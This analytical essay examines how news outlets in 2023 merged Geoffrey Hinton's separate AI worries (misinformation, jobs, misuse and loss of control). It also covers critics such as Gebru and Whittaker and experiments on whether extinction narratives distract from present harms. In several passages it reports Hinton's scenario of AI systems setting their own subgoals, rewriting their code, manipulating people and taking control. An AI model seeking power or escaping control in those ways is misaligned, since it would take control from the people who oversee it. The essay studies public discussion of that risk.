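Hinton said he focused on the problem of controlling AI because it was neglected. According to the transcript that Bennett and Cuevas published, he had gone public to attract "much more resources and many more creative scientists" to it. He also thought that countries could work together on it. He did not tell Bennett that fake news was less urgent or would do little harm. A speaker may reasonably choose a danger that speaking can do something about, even if another is more urgent.

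AI experts had arguably neglected the risk of takeover, but it was already part of public debate. The open letter calling for a pause had raised loss of control in March, and Elon Musk had been talking about it for years. According to Toronto Life, however, few AI experts took the idea of extreme harm in the near future seriously. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who advises Google DeepMind, told the magazine that Hinton's warning was a "thunderclap", partly because people rarely see anyone change sides.

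Hinton's success in drawing attention to the danger of an AI takeover then made it less neglected. By the autumn he had received more than a thousand interview requests and had dined with Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, to discuss what the country should do. Neglect was therefore a weaker reason to concentrate on takeover at the end of the year than it had been in May.

Hinton also never limited himself to loss of control. He took other worries to people who could change the law, recommending a basic income to the British government and discussing penalties for disinformation with Bernie Sanders. In October 2023 he and 23 other experts asked the leading AI laboratories to spend a third of their research and development budgets on making their systems safe and ethical. That request covers loss of control, but the word "ethical" makes it much broader.

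### "More urgent" than climate change

On the day of the Bennett interview, Hinton also told Reuters that AI might "end up being more urgent" than climate change. Reuters kept the word "urgent" in its headline, *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023). *Fortune* replaced it with "bigger" in the headline of Daniel (2023), *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, and in October Hogg repeated that Hinton thought AI had become a bigger threat than climate change.

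Calling AI a "bigger" risk than climate change implies that it is more serious, which Hinton had been careful not to say. He said that he would not like to devalue climate change, which was "a huge risk too". The difference, he said, was that people know what to do about the climate ("just stop burning carbon"), whereas with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do".

His reasoning makes sense if the more urgent problem is the one where work has to start first. Suppose two disasters are each 20 years away. Engineers know how to prevent one and need five years to do it, but preventing the other will take 20 years of research. Work on the second has to start today, while work on the first could wait 15 years. But this comparison understates the urgency of climate change, because each year's emissions add to the warming and governments that have known the remedy for decades have still not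 applied it.

Hinton told Reuters that the existential risk was close enough that people "ought to be working very hard right now". In December 2025 he told Zhao that the risks from people misusing AI were "more urgent" than the risk of a takeover. Both statements can be true, because a harm that arrives later may still need work now. But he used "urgent" both for harms that will arrive soon and for harms that need work now, without explaining the difference, so a reporter could quote him accurately in support of either ranking.

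### Lists that reporters read as rankings

Hinton listed six AI risks at the Collision conference in June 2023. The list is good evidence of which dangers he thought were distinct, but readers can't infer much from its order about which worried him most.

Hogg's claim about jobs seems to be based on such a list. Reporting on Hinton's appearance on *60 Minutes* that October, he wrote that Hinton's biggest worry "right now" was the labour market. But Hinton does not rank the risks in the transcript that accompanies an updated version of the programme, CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023). When the correspondent, Scott Pelley, asked, "The risks are what?", Hinton answered that a whole class of people might be unemployed and "not valued much" because machines now did their work.

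The programme's narration then added fake news, unintended bias in employment and policing, and battlefield robots as "other immediate risks". Later Hinton said that people had to get AI right because the systems "might take over". Unemployment was his first answer to Pelley's question about risks, but earlier in the broadcast he had called it "a serious worry" that AI systems might escape control by rewriting their own code. The order proves little either way, because the producers of an edited programme decide what viewers hear first.

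Hogg at least limited his claim to urgency with the words "right now". He was less accurate about military uses of AI, which he called a worry for "the longer run", although CBS had included battlefield robots among the immediate risks. *Humanity is at a ‘turning point’ with AI* (2023), a report on the same programme in U of T News, published by Hinton's university, opened with his decision to sound the alarm about the existential threat. The two reports could have given readers opposite ideas of what Hinton had gone on television to say.

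Hinton told Pelley in the interview, "I think my main message is there's enormous uncertainty about what's gonna happen next." He did not call any of the dangers the main one.

### His accounts from 2024 and 2025

At the AI for Good conference in May 2024, Hinton described how he came to go public. In the automatic transcript, Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), he says he became "acutely aware" of the existential threat at the beginning of 2023. He had been trying to work out how analog computers could run large language models on 30 watts instead of megawatts. The work convinced him that digital systems had an advantage no brain could have, because their copies can share what they learn. Around March he talked to other people who were frightened, such as the computer scientist Roger Grosse, and they encouraged him to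 speak out.

Thompson, who runs *The Atlantic*, asked Hinton what he feared in the next 12 months, apart from the existential threat. Hinton named cybercrime, which he said he knew "very little" about, and fake videos that could corrupt elections. To teach voters to be suspicious, he suggested that rich philanthropists broadcast convincing fake political advertisements a month or so before each election, with an admission at the end that they were fake.

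That plan has a deadline, because voters need a warning about fake videos before the election. Nobody could say by when researchers had to know how to control a superintelligent system. Hinton's short-term worries were urgent in the sense that they had a known deadline, even though he knew less about some of them than about neural networks.

Later in the interview, Thompson said Hinton had called AI systems getting their own subgoals "the biggest risk with AI". Hinton explained the problem without disputing the description. He had already corrected Thompson on other points, including a flattering story about his early insight into neural networks, so he probably would have objected if he had disagreed with the ranking.

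In December 2024, an interviewer in Stockholm asked Hinton to name the greatest risks posed by AI. According to the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he distinguished two kinds. The short-term risks, which he called "very important and very urgent", had mainly to do with people misusing AI, and the longer-term risk was AI taking over. He counted job losses as misuse, which stretches the word, since an insurer that replaces its clerks with a chatbot is using it as its makers intended. But job losses are like cyberattacks in that both could happen soon, while people are still in charge.

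Hinton was less worried than other people about discrimination by AI systems, which is a short-term risk. If a company trains a model on biased parole decisions, he said, the model will repeat the bias, but researchers can freeze the model and measure how biased it is, whereas people behave differently when they realise they are being measured. He had made the same argument to Thompson in May, and acknowledged that being "an old white male" might influence his view.

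In his speech at the Nobel banquet, which BetaKit printed, Hinton again called both kinds of danger urgent. Within a few sentences, he said that the short-term risks required "urgent and forceful attention" from governments and international organisations, and that "we urgently need research" on how to prevent AI systems from wanting to take control.

None of these accounts fully settles which danger Hinton considered the most serious. He usually reserves "existential" for an AI takeover, which suggests he thinks it has the worst possible outcome. But he also told the interviewer in Stockholm that one "crazy person" with an engineered virus could cause "endless chaos". Ranking the two by expected damage would require probabilities, and he said that people who were sure of a takeover were as crazy as people who were sure everything would be fine.

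### How far to trust his later accounts

Zhao asked Hinton in December 2025 what he had most wanted to tell the world when he left Google. Hinton replied that he had wanted to warn about superintelligent AI taking control. He said the risks from bad actors were more urgent, but a takeover was the risk that people "didn't seem to understand very well". He had similarly distinguished between how urgent a risk is and how neglected it is when talking to Bennett.

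By then Hinton had spent two and a half years as the best-known person warning about an AI takeover, and he may naturally have remembered his motives as clearer than they had been. He also got a date slightly wrong when he told Zhao that he had timed his departure so that he could speak freely to the *Times* on 1 May. The article appeared that day, but Metz had interviewed him the week before.

Hinton's memory of early 2023 is harder to reconcile with what he said at the time. He remembers already being acutely aware of an existential threat, but in March he told CBS that it concerned him "a bit". He was still working for Google, however, and he told Bennett that people who work for a company tend to censor themselves. He may also have become more alarmed over the following weeks, as he talked to Grosse and others. The CBS interview is a good reason to doubt his account of when his views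 changed, but a weaker reason to doubt his account of what he wanted to say in May.

Hinton told Bennett the same thing four days after the *Times* article, so the point hardly depends on his later recollections. His earlier history also supports it. He had worried about Putin, fake news and autonomous weapons for years while he worked at Google, and had not resigned over them. His belief that AI might soon be smarter than people was new. Even so, he told Zhao that he had always planned to retire at 75 and was "leaving Google anyway", so his fear of a takeover better explains what he wanted to say when he left than why he left.

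## How headlines and interviews turned several worries into one

Many outlets had already published accounts of Hinton's resignation by 5 May, when he told Bennett that he wanted to talk about AI taking control from people. Their writers often had not spoken to him and worked from Metz's article in the *Times*. Metz had listed the worries separately, but he placed some sentences in ways that made the worries easy to treat as one.

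### The *Times* article, read closely

The headline of Metz's article used one general noun, "Danger". The text just below it read that Hinton "worries it will cause serious harm", while his photo caption used the weaker "could cause". Someone who read only the large type would know that he feared harm, but not what kind or who would do it.

In the text, Metz separated the dangers twice. Near the top he described the fears of "many industry insiders" that generative AI, which produces text and images, was already a tool for misinformation and could be a risk to jobs soon and to humanity "somewhere down the line". In the second half he gave Hinton's own worries in the same order, with the time markers "immediate", "in time" and "down the road".

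Hinton's most quoted remark, about how hard it is to stop "bad actors" from using AI for "bad things", appears apart from his own list of worries. Metz put it directly after the insiders' fears, which end with a risk to humanity, so a reader could easily conclude that AI would threaten humanity through bad actors. The remark would have fitted better after the mention of misinformation, which bad actors already spread. Metz did not report what question Hinton was answering, so readers can't tell from the article which harm he had in mind.

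Killer robots that obey their owners are a case of misuse, but Metz included them in his paragraph on the threat to humanity, which is mostly about loss of control. After a quotation about AI becoming smarter than people, he wrote that many experts considered "this threat" hypothetical. The experts probably meant superhuman AI, but a reader who had just read about killer robots could think those were hypothetical too. Armed forces were already using weapons that were autonomous by some definitions.

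The remedies near the end have a similar problem. Metz reported that Hinton saw little hope of stopping the race without global regulation, and that the best hope was for leading scientists to work together on controlling the technology. This is a sensible response to loss of control, but it would do nothing for a paralegal who loses her job to software that is already under control.

### "Danger", "dangers" and "threat"

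Most headlines elsewhere also used a general noun, though usually in the plural. Hinton warned of "dangers" in the BBC's headline and in *The Independent*'s *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits job* (Shirreff, 2023). Popular Science used the same word in *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. The South China Morning Post's headline, *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton quits Google to warn the world*, mentioned a warning but not its subject.

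Hinton had used the word "dangers" himself in his tweet about the *Times* article, and CNN put it in quotation marks in its opening sentence. Four dangers with different causes are also hard to fit into a dozen words. The word is accurate as a summary, and readers can at least tell from the plural that there are several. But anyone who stops at the headline has to guess which ones. A clerk whose office has just bought a chatbot will probably guess differently from someone who has just watched a film about robots.

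A general noun also makes it easy for the words around it to change. The BBC reported that Hinton found "some of the dangers of AI chatbots" to be "quite scary". In the photo caption for *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns of immediate danger as he resigns*, Business Post wrote that he described "the dangers of AI" that way, without "some" or "chatbots".

The "immediate danger" in the headline of Ireland's Business Post is a bigger change. Metz had used "immediate" only for the flood of false content, but Business Post explained its headline by citing both misinformation and chatbots exceeding human intelligence. Hinton had told the BBC that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people, though he thought they might be soon.

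A few headlines were more specific. PC Gamer's *'Godfather of Deep Learning' quits Google and warns of AI dangers* went on to quote Hinton about control. Silicon UK's headline, *Godfather Of AI, Geoffrey Hinton, Quits Google*, did not mention any danger.

The table sorts 16 headlines from the first nine days of May by the worry a reader could identify from the headline alone. The sample is not systematic. It leaves out most of the world's press, several of the articles draw on the same interview, and *Fortune* appears four times. One of those four articles, published on 8 May, is about Hinton's comparison of AI with climate change (Fortune, 2023).

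| Date | Source | Words in the headline | Worry a reader could identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Metz, *The New York Times* | "Danger Ahead" | None |
| 1 May | The Verge, as listed by Truth or Fiction | "regrets and fears about his life's work" | None |
| 1 May | Prakash, *Fortune* | "bad actors from using it for bad things" | Misuse |
| Early May | CNN | "dangers" | None |
| Early May | South China Morning Post | "dangers posed by the technology" | None |
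| Early May | Business Post | "immediate danger" | None |
| Early May | Silicon UK | "Quits Google" | None |
| Early May | PC Gamer | "whether they can control it" | Loss of control |
| 2 May | BBC | "warns of dangers" | None |
| 2 May | Shirreff, *The Independent* | "warns of dangers" | None |
| 2 May | DW | "fears about the field" | None |
| 2 May | Taylor, *Fortune* | "set itself objectives like gaining power" | Loss of control |
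| 4 May | Hamilton, *Fortune* | "scared tech will get smarter than humans" | Loss of control, by implication |
| 6 May | Reuters | "threat to world" | None |
| 8 May | PetaPixel | "More Urgent Threat Than Climate Change" | None |
| 8 May | Fortune | "bigger threat" | None |

Twelve of the 16 headlines do not specify what worried Hinton. Three refer to loss of control and one to misuse. None mentions job losses or false content, which Metz had listed before the threat to humanity.

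*Fortune*'s headlines were clearer than most, but their subject changed from day to day. A regular reader would have read about misuse on Monday, AI that seeks power on Tuesday, AI that is smarter than people on Thursday, and a comparison with climate change the following Monday. Because Hinton was the source each time, the reader could reasonably have thought he was describing one danger in four ways.

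### Which worries reporters picked out

When a headline was vague, the line beneath it was often more specific, and false content came up much more often there than in headlines. Silicon UK wrote that Hinton had resigned to speak openly about "misinformation and the dangers of AI", listing misinformation separately from the other dangers. DW's summary said that scientists should make sure they control AI before expanding it, and that AI could create "convincing hoaxes". The South China Morning Post mentioned jobs and misinformation.

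The second sentence of Silicon UK's article listed misinformation, the job market and an "existential risk" from the creation of a true digital intelligence as separate worries. It credited all three to the *Times* and put "existential risk" in quotation marks, although Metz never used the phrase and had written of a "threat to humanity". The meaning is close, but Metz also explained that the threat might come from AI systems behaving unexpectedly and running code on their own. Silicon UK left out that explanation and attributed the risk simply to the creation of a digital intelligence.

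Hinton's worry about false content may have been popular in the coverage because readers could picture it more easily than an AI takeover. Prakash mentioned the fake images of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket that had spread online a few weeks earlier.

Some outlets treated false content as the main subject of the *Times* article. A count of the sentences contradicts PetaPixel's claim that Hinton "primarily focused" on it. When setting out Hinton's own worries, Metz gave one sentence to false content, four to jobs, and three to the threat to humanity, including the one about killer robots. A paragraph about machines becoming smarter than people follows.

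The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction narrowed the worries in the same way. It examined the claim that Hinton had spoken about the risks posed by AI, but gave only one example of those risks, a likely increase in disinformation and misinformation. It also quoted several paragraphs of the *Times* article, including Hinton's view that AI systems were overtaking human intelligence in some ways. Nothing it wrote was false, but a reader looking for what Hinton feared would have come away with only one worry.

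*The Week*, a British news magazine, focused on bad actors instead. A subheading in *Geoffrey Hinton: the ‘Godfather of AI’ who quit Google to warn about technology* puts "Bad actors will use it for bad things" in quotation marks. Hinton had said that it was hard to see how to prevent this. The two statements are related, but someone who says misuse is hard to prevent has not predicted any particular misuse, and has raised the question of what might help.

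Some headlines named an outcome but not its cause. Goodyear's *The "godfather of AI" says he's worried about "the end of people"* reported an interview on the radio programme *As It Happens*, in which Hinton said it was "conceivable" that advanced intelligence could take over from people, which would mean the end of them. The headline left out the cause, so a reader could equally have thought he meant a terrorist with an engineered virus.

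### Quotations moved next to each other

A reporter can change what a quotation means just by moving it next to another one. In the third paragraph of his article, Metz reports Hinton's partial regret without giving a reason for it. Hinton's consolation follows in the fourth, that if he had not done the work, "somebody else would have". The remark about bad actors comes after two more paragraphs, which are about the technology industry.

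In the headline of Prakash's *Fortune* article, published the same day, Hinton says he regrets his life's work "because it can be hard to stop" bad actors. In the text, she put his remark about bad actors directly before his remark about consoling himself with an "excuse", as if he had said them together. The excuse then seems to be for having equipped bad actors.

Suppose a cook tells a reporter that part of her regrets opening a restaurant, and a few minutes later says that it is hard to keep rats out of a kitchen. She may regret opening the restaurant because of the rats or for another reason, such as the long hours, and the reporter would have to ask. Prakash asked Hinton for comment, but Hinton did not reply before the article appeared.

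*Fortune* then repeated the connection on 2 May, when Taylor also wrote that Hinton regretted his work because people might misuse AI. She used the same two quotations in the same reversed order. Her headline, however, was about AI seeking power, so the one article presented both a fear of AI itself and regret over how people might use it.

Other outlets joined the worries more loosely. The Verge's opening, which Truth or Fiction reproduced, kept the two quotations in Metz's order but dropped the paragraphs between them. The *Times* had separated the worries most carefully, but it was also among the first to join them, in a tweet from its own account. The tweet announced that Hinton had quit to speak freely about the risks posed by AI and then quoted the remark about bad actors. Anybody who saw only the tweet would have thought that misuse was the risk he had quit to discuss.

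Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* combined two worries in one sentence, reporting that AI might eventually "not only eliminate jobs but even get rid of humanity itself" if it learned to read and write code on its own. The phrase "not only" makes extinction sound like a later stage of job loss. Neowin also gave the wrong condition, since AI systems could already write code in May 2023. Metz had reported that Hinton was worried about people letting the systems run that code.

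### From "a part of him" to "I regret"

Metz wrote that "a part of him, he said, now regrets his life's work". Some outlets, including Popular Science, kept the qualification. *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, left it out of the headline but included it in the line below.

The BBC wrote that Hinton had expressed his regret in "a statement" to the *New York Times*, making a remark from a long conversation sound like a prepared confession. Mind Matters, an American website about natural and artificial intelligence, went furthest with the headline "Godfather of AI: I Regret What I've Done", although Cade Metz's article in the *Times* contains no such first-person sentence.

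Metz's ending may have encouraged this. He reported that Hinton used to answer questions about working on dangerous technology by paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American effort to build the atomic bomb. Hinton would say that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. Metz then closed with "He does not say that anymore." The line does not mention regret, but it strongly suggests it.

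By 6 May, Hinton had complained that he had conceded only "slight regrets", and only under pressure. The *Times* still used the title *The Godfather of A.I. Has Some Regrets* (2023) for the 30 May episode of its podcast *The Daily*, in which Metz discussed Hinton, though that wording is closer to "slight regrets" than to regret for his life's work.

Later reports seem to contradict each other about whether Hinton had regrets. In October 2023, U of T News wrote that he had none, because of the technology's enormous potential benefits. Rothman, who had interviewed him at length for *The New Yorker*, also told WNYC Studios that Hinton did not regret what he had done. But TMTPost's *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* reported that he felt a form of regret as AI advanced faster than he had expected.

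The weekend before he received the Nobel Prize in December 2024, Hinton said he had no "guilty regret" about his work, according to CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024). He defined this as regret for doing something you knew at the time you should not do, and said he "would do the same again" in the same circumstances. He still thought the work might have been unfortunate, because superintelligence was coming sooner than he had expected, and he wished he had thought about safety earlier.

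Most of the reports can be true together if Hinton meant guilt when he denied having regrets, and disappointment at how things were turning out when he admitted to some. The first-person headline in Mind Matters is the hardest to defend, because "what I've done" sounds like guilt.

Hinton's own explanation also counts against *Fortune*'s claim that he had misgivings because of misuse. In 2024 he attributed them to how fast superintelligence was arriving. When an interviewer for the Nobel Prize asked him on 6 December that year what he could have done differently in his career, he said he would like to have been concerned about "this existential threat" sooner, and did not mention bad actors. He may have felt differently in May 2023, but there is no sign that misuse was his reason then either.

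### A missing person and a borrowed phrase

Hinton gave the BBC a scenario in which somebody like Putin decides to give robots the ability to create their own subgoals. Taylor's headline in *Fortune* changed this to a scenario in which artificial intelligence "begins to set itself objectives". Her first sentence went further and described "chatbots like ChatGPT" beginning to seek power. Her version left out Putin and replaced the robots with a product that many of her readers used.

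She quoted the exchange accurately further down, including the part about Putin. The headline was also right that the story ends in loss of control. But it left out the person who takes the first step, so the change seems to happen inside the machine by itself. In Hinton's version, governments could act, for example by forbidding companies to sell systems that set their own subgoals or by keeping the most capable ones away from armies. A reader of the headline might think the only remedy was to stop using chatbots.

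Another kind of error was to attribute someone else's words to Hinton. The South China Morning Post ran a report from the news agency Agence France-Presse saying he had told the *Times* that advances in AI posed "profound risks to society and humanity". In Metz's article, those words come from the March open letter calling for a pause. They appear in the paragraph right after Hinton's remark about bad actors, and two paragraphs later the article reports that he did not sign the letter.

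The mistake seems to have come from the agency, because the Daily Star's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google* printed the same sentence, and two newspapers are unlikely to have made the same slip independently. But the South China Morning Post made it more prominent by repeating it in the summary under its headline. Hamilton, writing for the Associated Press, correctly attributed the phrase to the letter.

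The error made Hinton appear to support a letter whose request for a pause he thought made no sense. It also replaced his separate worries with the phrase "society and humanity", which was so broad that readers couldn't tell from it whether he was worried about elections or extinction.

The agency also made one of Hinton's worries the cause of two others. It reported him as saying that competition between technology giants was pushing companies to release AI at dangerous speeds, "risking jobs and spreading misinformation". Metz had described the competition in one paragraph, false content in the next and jobs in the one after. He did not report that Hinton thought translators might lose work because of this competition. Even without it, a translation company would have the same motive to buy software from a single careful supplier.

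### NPR's gloss and the AP's four headings

The clearest case of one worry being substituted for another comes from Allyn, a reporter who had interviewed Hinton. In the NPR report broadcast on 28 May, Allyn played a recording in which Hinton warned that AI systems smarter than people "might get bad motives and take control". Allyn's own explanation to listeners was that Hinton did not mean robots storming the White House, but something closer to an ability to run "sophisticated disinformation campaigns" that might disrupt an election.

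Immediately after the gloss, Hinton is heard saying that "this" was not just a science fiction problem and would probably arrive fairly soon. The placement makes "this" seem to mean disinformation, but the words fit machines taking control much better, which suggests that Hinton was still talking about that. AI was already producing disinformation in May 2023, so it was neither science fiction nor still to come.

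Hinton did think that AI might gain power by manipulating people, so a more charitable reading is that Allyn was condensing an unaired remark about this. But Allyn did not specify whether an AI system seeking power or a candidate seeking votes would run the campaigns. Most listeners would have thought of the candidate, because that was the kind of campaign they had heard about.

Snoop Dogg, whose clip opened the same report, got closer to Hinton's meaning. He had understood that AI was unsafe because the systems had "their own minds" and would start doing as they pleased. "Snoop gets it," Hinton had already told *Wired* on 8 May, as Fortune reported.

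The Associated Press made a similar substitution in an explainer about what it billed as the four dangers that most worried Hinton. *Fortune* ran the text on 4 May under a headline about technology becoming smarter than people. Hamilton promised "a look at Hinton's biggest concerns" and organised the article under four headings, but they do not correspond to four dangers:

- "It's all about the neural networks" compares the number of connections in a brain with the number in a large language model.
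- "AI may already be smarter than us" covers how quickly AI systems learn and share knowledge.
- "Wars and rumors of wars" is about people using AI to sway elections and fight wars.
- "A shortage of solutions" is about how hard it would be to stop a power like Russia from using AI to dominate others.

The explainer names two harms, both forms of misuse and both under the heading about wars. It does not mention job losses. Its comparisons with the brain are steps in Hinton's argument about loss of control, but it never reaches the argument's conclusion. Under the heading about wars, Hamilton asked what AI systems smarter than people would do. He answered that malicious people or states might "simply co-opt them", which describes what people might do with the systems rather than what the systems themselves would do.

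Hamilton was working from Hinton's interview with *MIT Technology Review*, in which he did say that subgoals were worrying even without a bad actor. A short explainer has to leave things out, and killer robots in Ukraine are easier to explain than subgoals. But a reader frightened by "How do we survive that?" in the headline would have finished the article believing that the danger was Putin.

### The "godfather"

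Almost every outlet introduced Hinton as the "godfather of AI", a nickname that had broadened over the years. In March 2016 the University of Toronto titled a notice "The Godfather of Deep Learning". Deep learning is the branch of AI that uses neural networks with many layers, and Hinton had done as much as anyone to develop it. The university still used that form of the nickname in January 2018, in *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton* (2018), with "godfather" in quotation marks.

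By May 2023 most reporters had widened Hinton's title from godfather of deep learning to "the Godfather of AI", though PC Gamer kept the narrower version. Some readers first saw the broader title in the *Times* article. The journalist Robert Wright had interviewed Hinton for a magazine published in the winter of 1984. Wright (2026) recalled learning of the title from a *Times* story four decades later and concluding that the approach Hinton had championed had apparently worked.

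Some reports gave the title "godfather of AI" to more than one person. Reuters called Hinton "one of the 'godfathers of AI'", and the BBC gave the same title to Bengio and mentioned LeCun as the third winner of their Turing Award. "The godfather of AI warns" sounds like the verdict of the field's founder. If headlines had also used the plural, readers would have had more reason to ask what the others thought, and LeCun's disagreement with Hinton about AI takeover would have been more obvious.

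Hinton's attitude to being called the "godfather of AI" seems to have changed. When the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, was new, the University of Toronto reported that he had told *The Daily Telegraph* he felt "slightly embarrassed" by the name. Goodyear later described it as a name Hinton embraces. When Bartlett told him in 2025 that people called him the godfather of AI, he answered, "Yes, they do," according to The Singju Post's transcript.

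The nickname "the godfather of AI" helped merge the worries by giving them all the same authority. Hinton knows as much as anyone about how neural networks learn, which bears directly on whether they might become smarter than people, but much less on how voters react to fake videos or how many paralegals law firms will employ. He told the BBC that he was an expert on the science, not on policy. Readers who see every worry presented as a warning from "the godfather" can't tell which ones draw on what he knows best.

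In the *Telegraph* interview, Hinton said that everybody could benefit from higher productivity in a sensibly organised society, and that the problem was "the way the benefits are shared out". The university presented this as a reason not to fear automation. When he made nearly the same argument to Bennett in May 2023, it was presented as one of the warnings from the "godfather of AI".

### Vague danger in the wider press

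Reporters were already writing about AI in more alarming and less specific terms before Hinton resigned. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. It covers the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI in 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN and the *Daily Mail*.

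They then used a program to label each sentence with "frames", the kinds of situation its words describe. A sentence in which artists warn against AI-generated images, for example, contains a "Warning" frame with the artists as speaker. The share of Warning frames rose to as much as three times its earlier level. Frames for a risky situation, which can leave out who or what is at risk, grew faster than frames that must include it. The researchers thought this might mean that risks were becoming "undirected".

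To check what lay behind the numbers, two people separately read 400 sentences about danger, half from each period. Both found that AI was the source of the danger about twice as often after ChatGPT's release. Both also found that very broad or unspecified threats had roughly doubled:

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| AI is the source of danger, first coder | 35% | 64% |
| AI is the source of danger, second coder | 31% | 67.5% |
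| Threat is very broad or unspecified, first coder | 13% | 28% |
| Threat is very broad or unspecified, second coder | 16% | 30.5% |

Readers saw a much larger increase, because the number of articles also grew. The sites published an average of 132 articles a month about AI before the release and 842 after it, more than six times as many. Danger-related frames also rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of all frames. Multiplying these increases suggests that sentences about unspecified AI threats became roughly 15 times as common, even if articles stayed the same length.

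However, the press still covered specific dangers alongside vague ones. Ryazanov and colleagues named specific dangers, such as fraud and abuse with AI tools, as the first reason for the more alarmed tone, and broad threats as the second. The press also reported a wider variety of specific harms, including chatbots damaging people's mental health.

Hinton's resignation falls in the last month of the study's data, but the study does not analyze coverage of him separately. It therefore cannot show whether that coverage was vaguer than the rest, or whether it made later articles vaguer. The study also excludes the *Times* because the newspaper charges for access. That is a real gap in a study of AI news, since Metz alone had written more than 200 of the 3,098 articles in an earlier four-outlet study that it cites.

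The researchers also judged sentences one at a time. The BBC's article on Hinton starts with "growing dangers" and soon describes a specific one, robots that seek power. A coder who drew the opening sentence would still have counted the threat as unspecified. How much this matters depends on how many people read past the opening, which the researchers did not measure.

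## Whether merging the worries did any harm

Merging Hinton's worries could have done more than leave readers a little less informed. It could have drawn attention away from people AI was already hurting, steered governments towards the wrong remedies, or led readers to dismiss well-supported warnings along with a doubtful one. Women who had worked at Google made the complaint about attention first, within days of his resignation.

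### Timnit Gebru and the harms already happening

In 2020 Google ousted Timnit Gebru, a leader of its research on AI ethics, in a dispute over a paper she had co-written about large language models. In the paper, published in March 2021, Gebru and her co-authors warned that these models were biased, expensive and bad for the environment, and that they could mislead the public with text that only seemed to mean something.

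Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead the same team and whom Google also forced out, was upset that Hinton had said nothing at the time despite his powerful position there. In *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, O'Brien (2023) quoted her as saying that he was "skipping over" discrimination, hate language and nonconsensual pornography to worry about "something farther off".

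Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face objected to people interpreting the resignation as a sign that AI had become so dangerous that even its pioneers were quitting. She thought that "the people who have caused the problem are now jumping ship", according to Creative Collaboration's *Warning of AI’s danger, pioneer Geoffrey Hinton quits Google to speak freely* (2023). Her complaint was about responsibility, and it would apply even if every newspaper had listed Hinton's worries separately.

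Hinton made matters worse in his 2 May CNN interview, which Korn reported. When the interviewer asked about Gebru's critique, he said that her group's concerns were "rather different" from his and "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of AI becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. Mohammad Hosseini, a researcher at Northwestern University, quoted the answer in an opinion piece for West Hawaii Today (2023) and suspected that Hinton was belittling a braver colleague.

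Hinton was right by the definition of "existential", since an AI takeover might end humanity and a biased hiring program will not. But "existentially serious" can also sound like a judgement about whose suffering counts. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, took him to mean "Those aren't existential to me", because the harms fall mostly on Black people, women, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs.

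Whittaker had organised Google employees against a contract for military drone technology, and said Hinton had not supported them either. In her view, ghost stories about machines distract people from the few corporations that decide what AI does and whom it serves. Hinton had told CNN that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company. She answered that this was true "if personal ease is your metric", but that employees have more power when they refuse as a group to do the work.

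Geoff Bennett put the distraction argument to Hinton on 5 May. Hinton replied, "I don't want to distract from those," referring to misinformation, fraud and discrimination, and added that people should be working on them too, according to Bennett and Cuevas. His proposal to spend about as much on controlling AI as on making it more powerful did not require taking money from research on discrimination.

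Hinton's reply answered the charge about attention but not the one about his silence in 2020. Neither charge was really about merging the worries. Mitchell and Whittaker objected to Hinton separating his worry from theirs and then talking mostly about his own. If reporters had followed his distinctions exactly, they would have written more about AI takeover and less about fake videos, which would have given his critics more to object to.

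### Three experiments on distraction

In 2023, *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes this line. The editorial assumes that people have a limited amount of worry, so those who worry more about extinction will worry less about bias.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this assumption on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. All three included Americans, and the second also included 1,500 British participants. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various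 outcomes were, and how much each would matter.

The headlines about extinction did affect people. On a scale from 1 to 5, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If worry were limited, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

| What participants rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after reading about extinction | Adjusted P-value |
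|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

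A low P-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference so large, and researchers usually call a result significant if its P-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and anyone who runs that many tests will get some low P-values by chance.

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one of those is significant. The seventh is a drop of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms, about the same as if 42 people in every 100 had lowered their rating by one point. This drop narrowly missed significance and disappeared when the researchers repeated the measurement with more people. A small distraction effect is therefore still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

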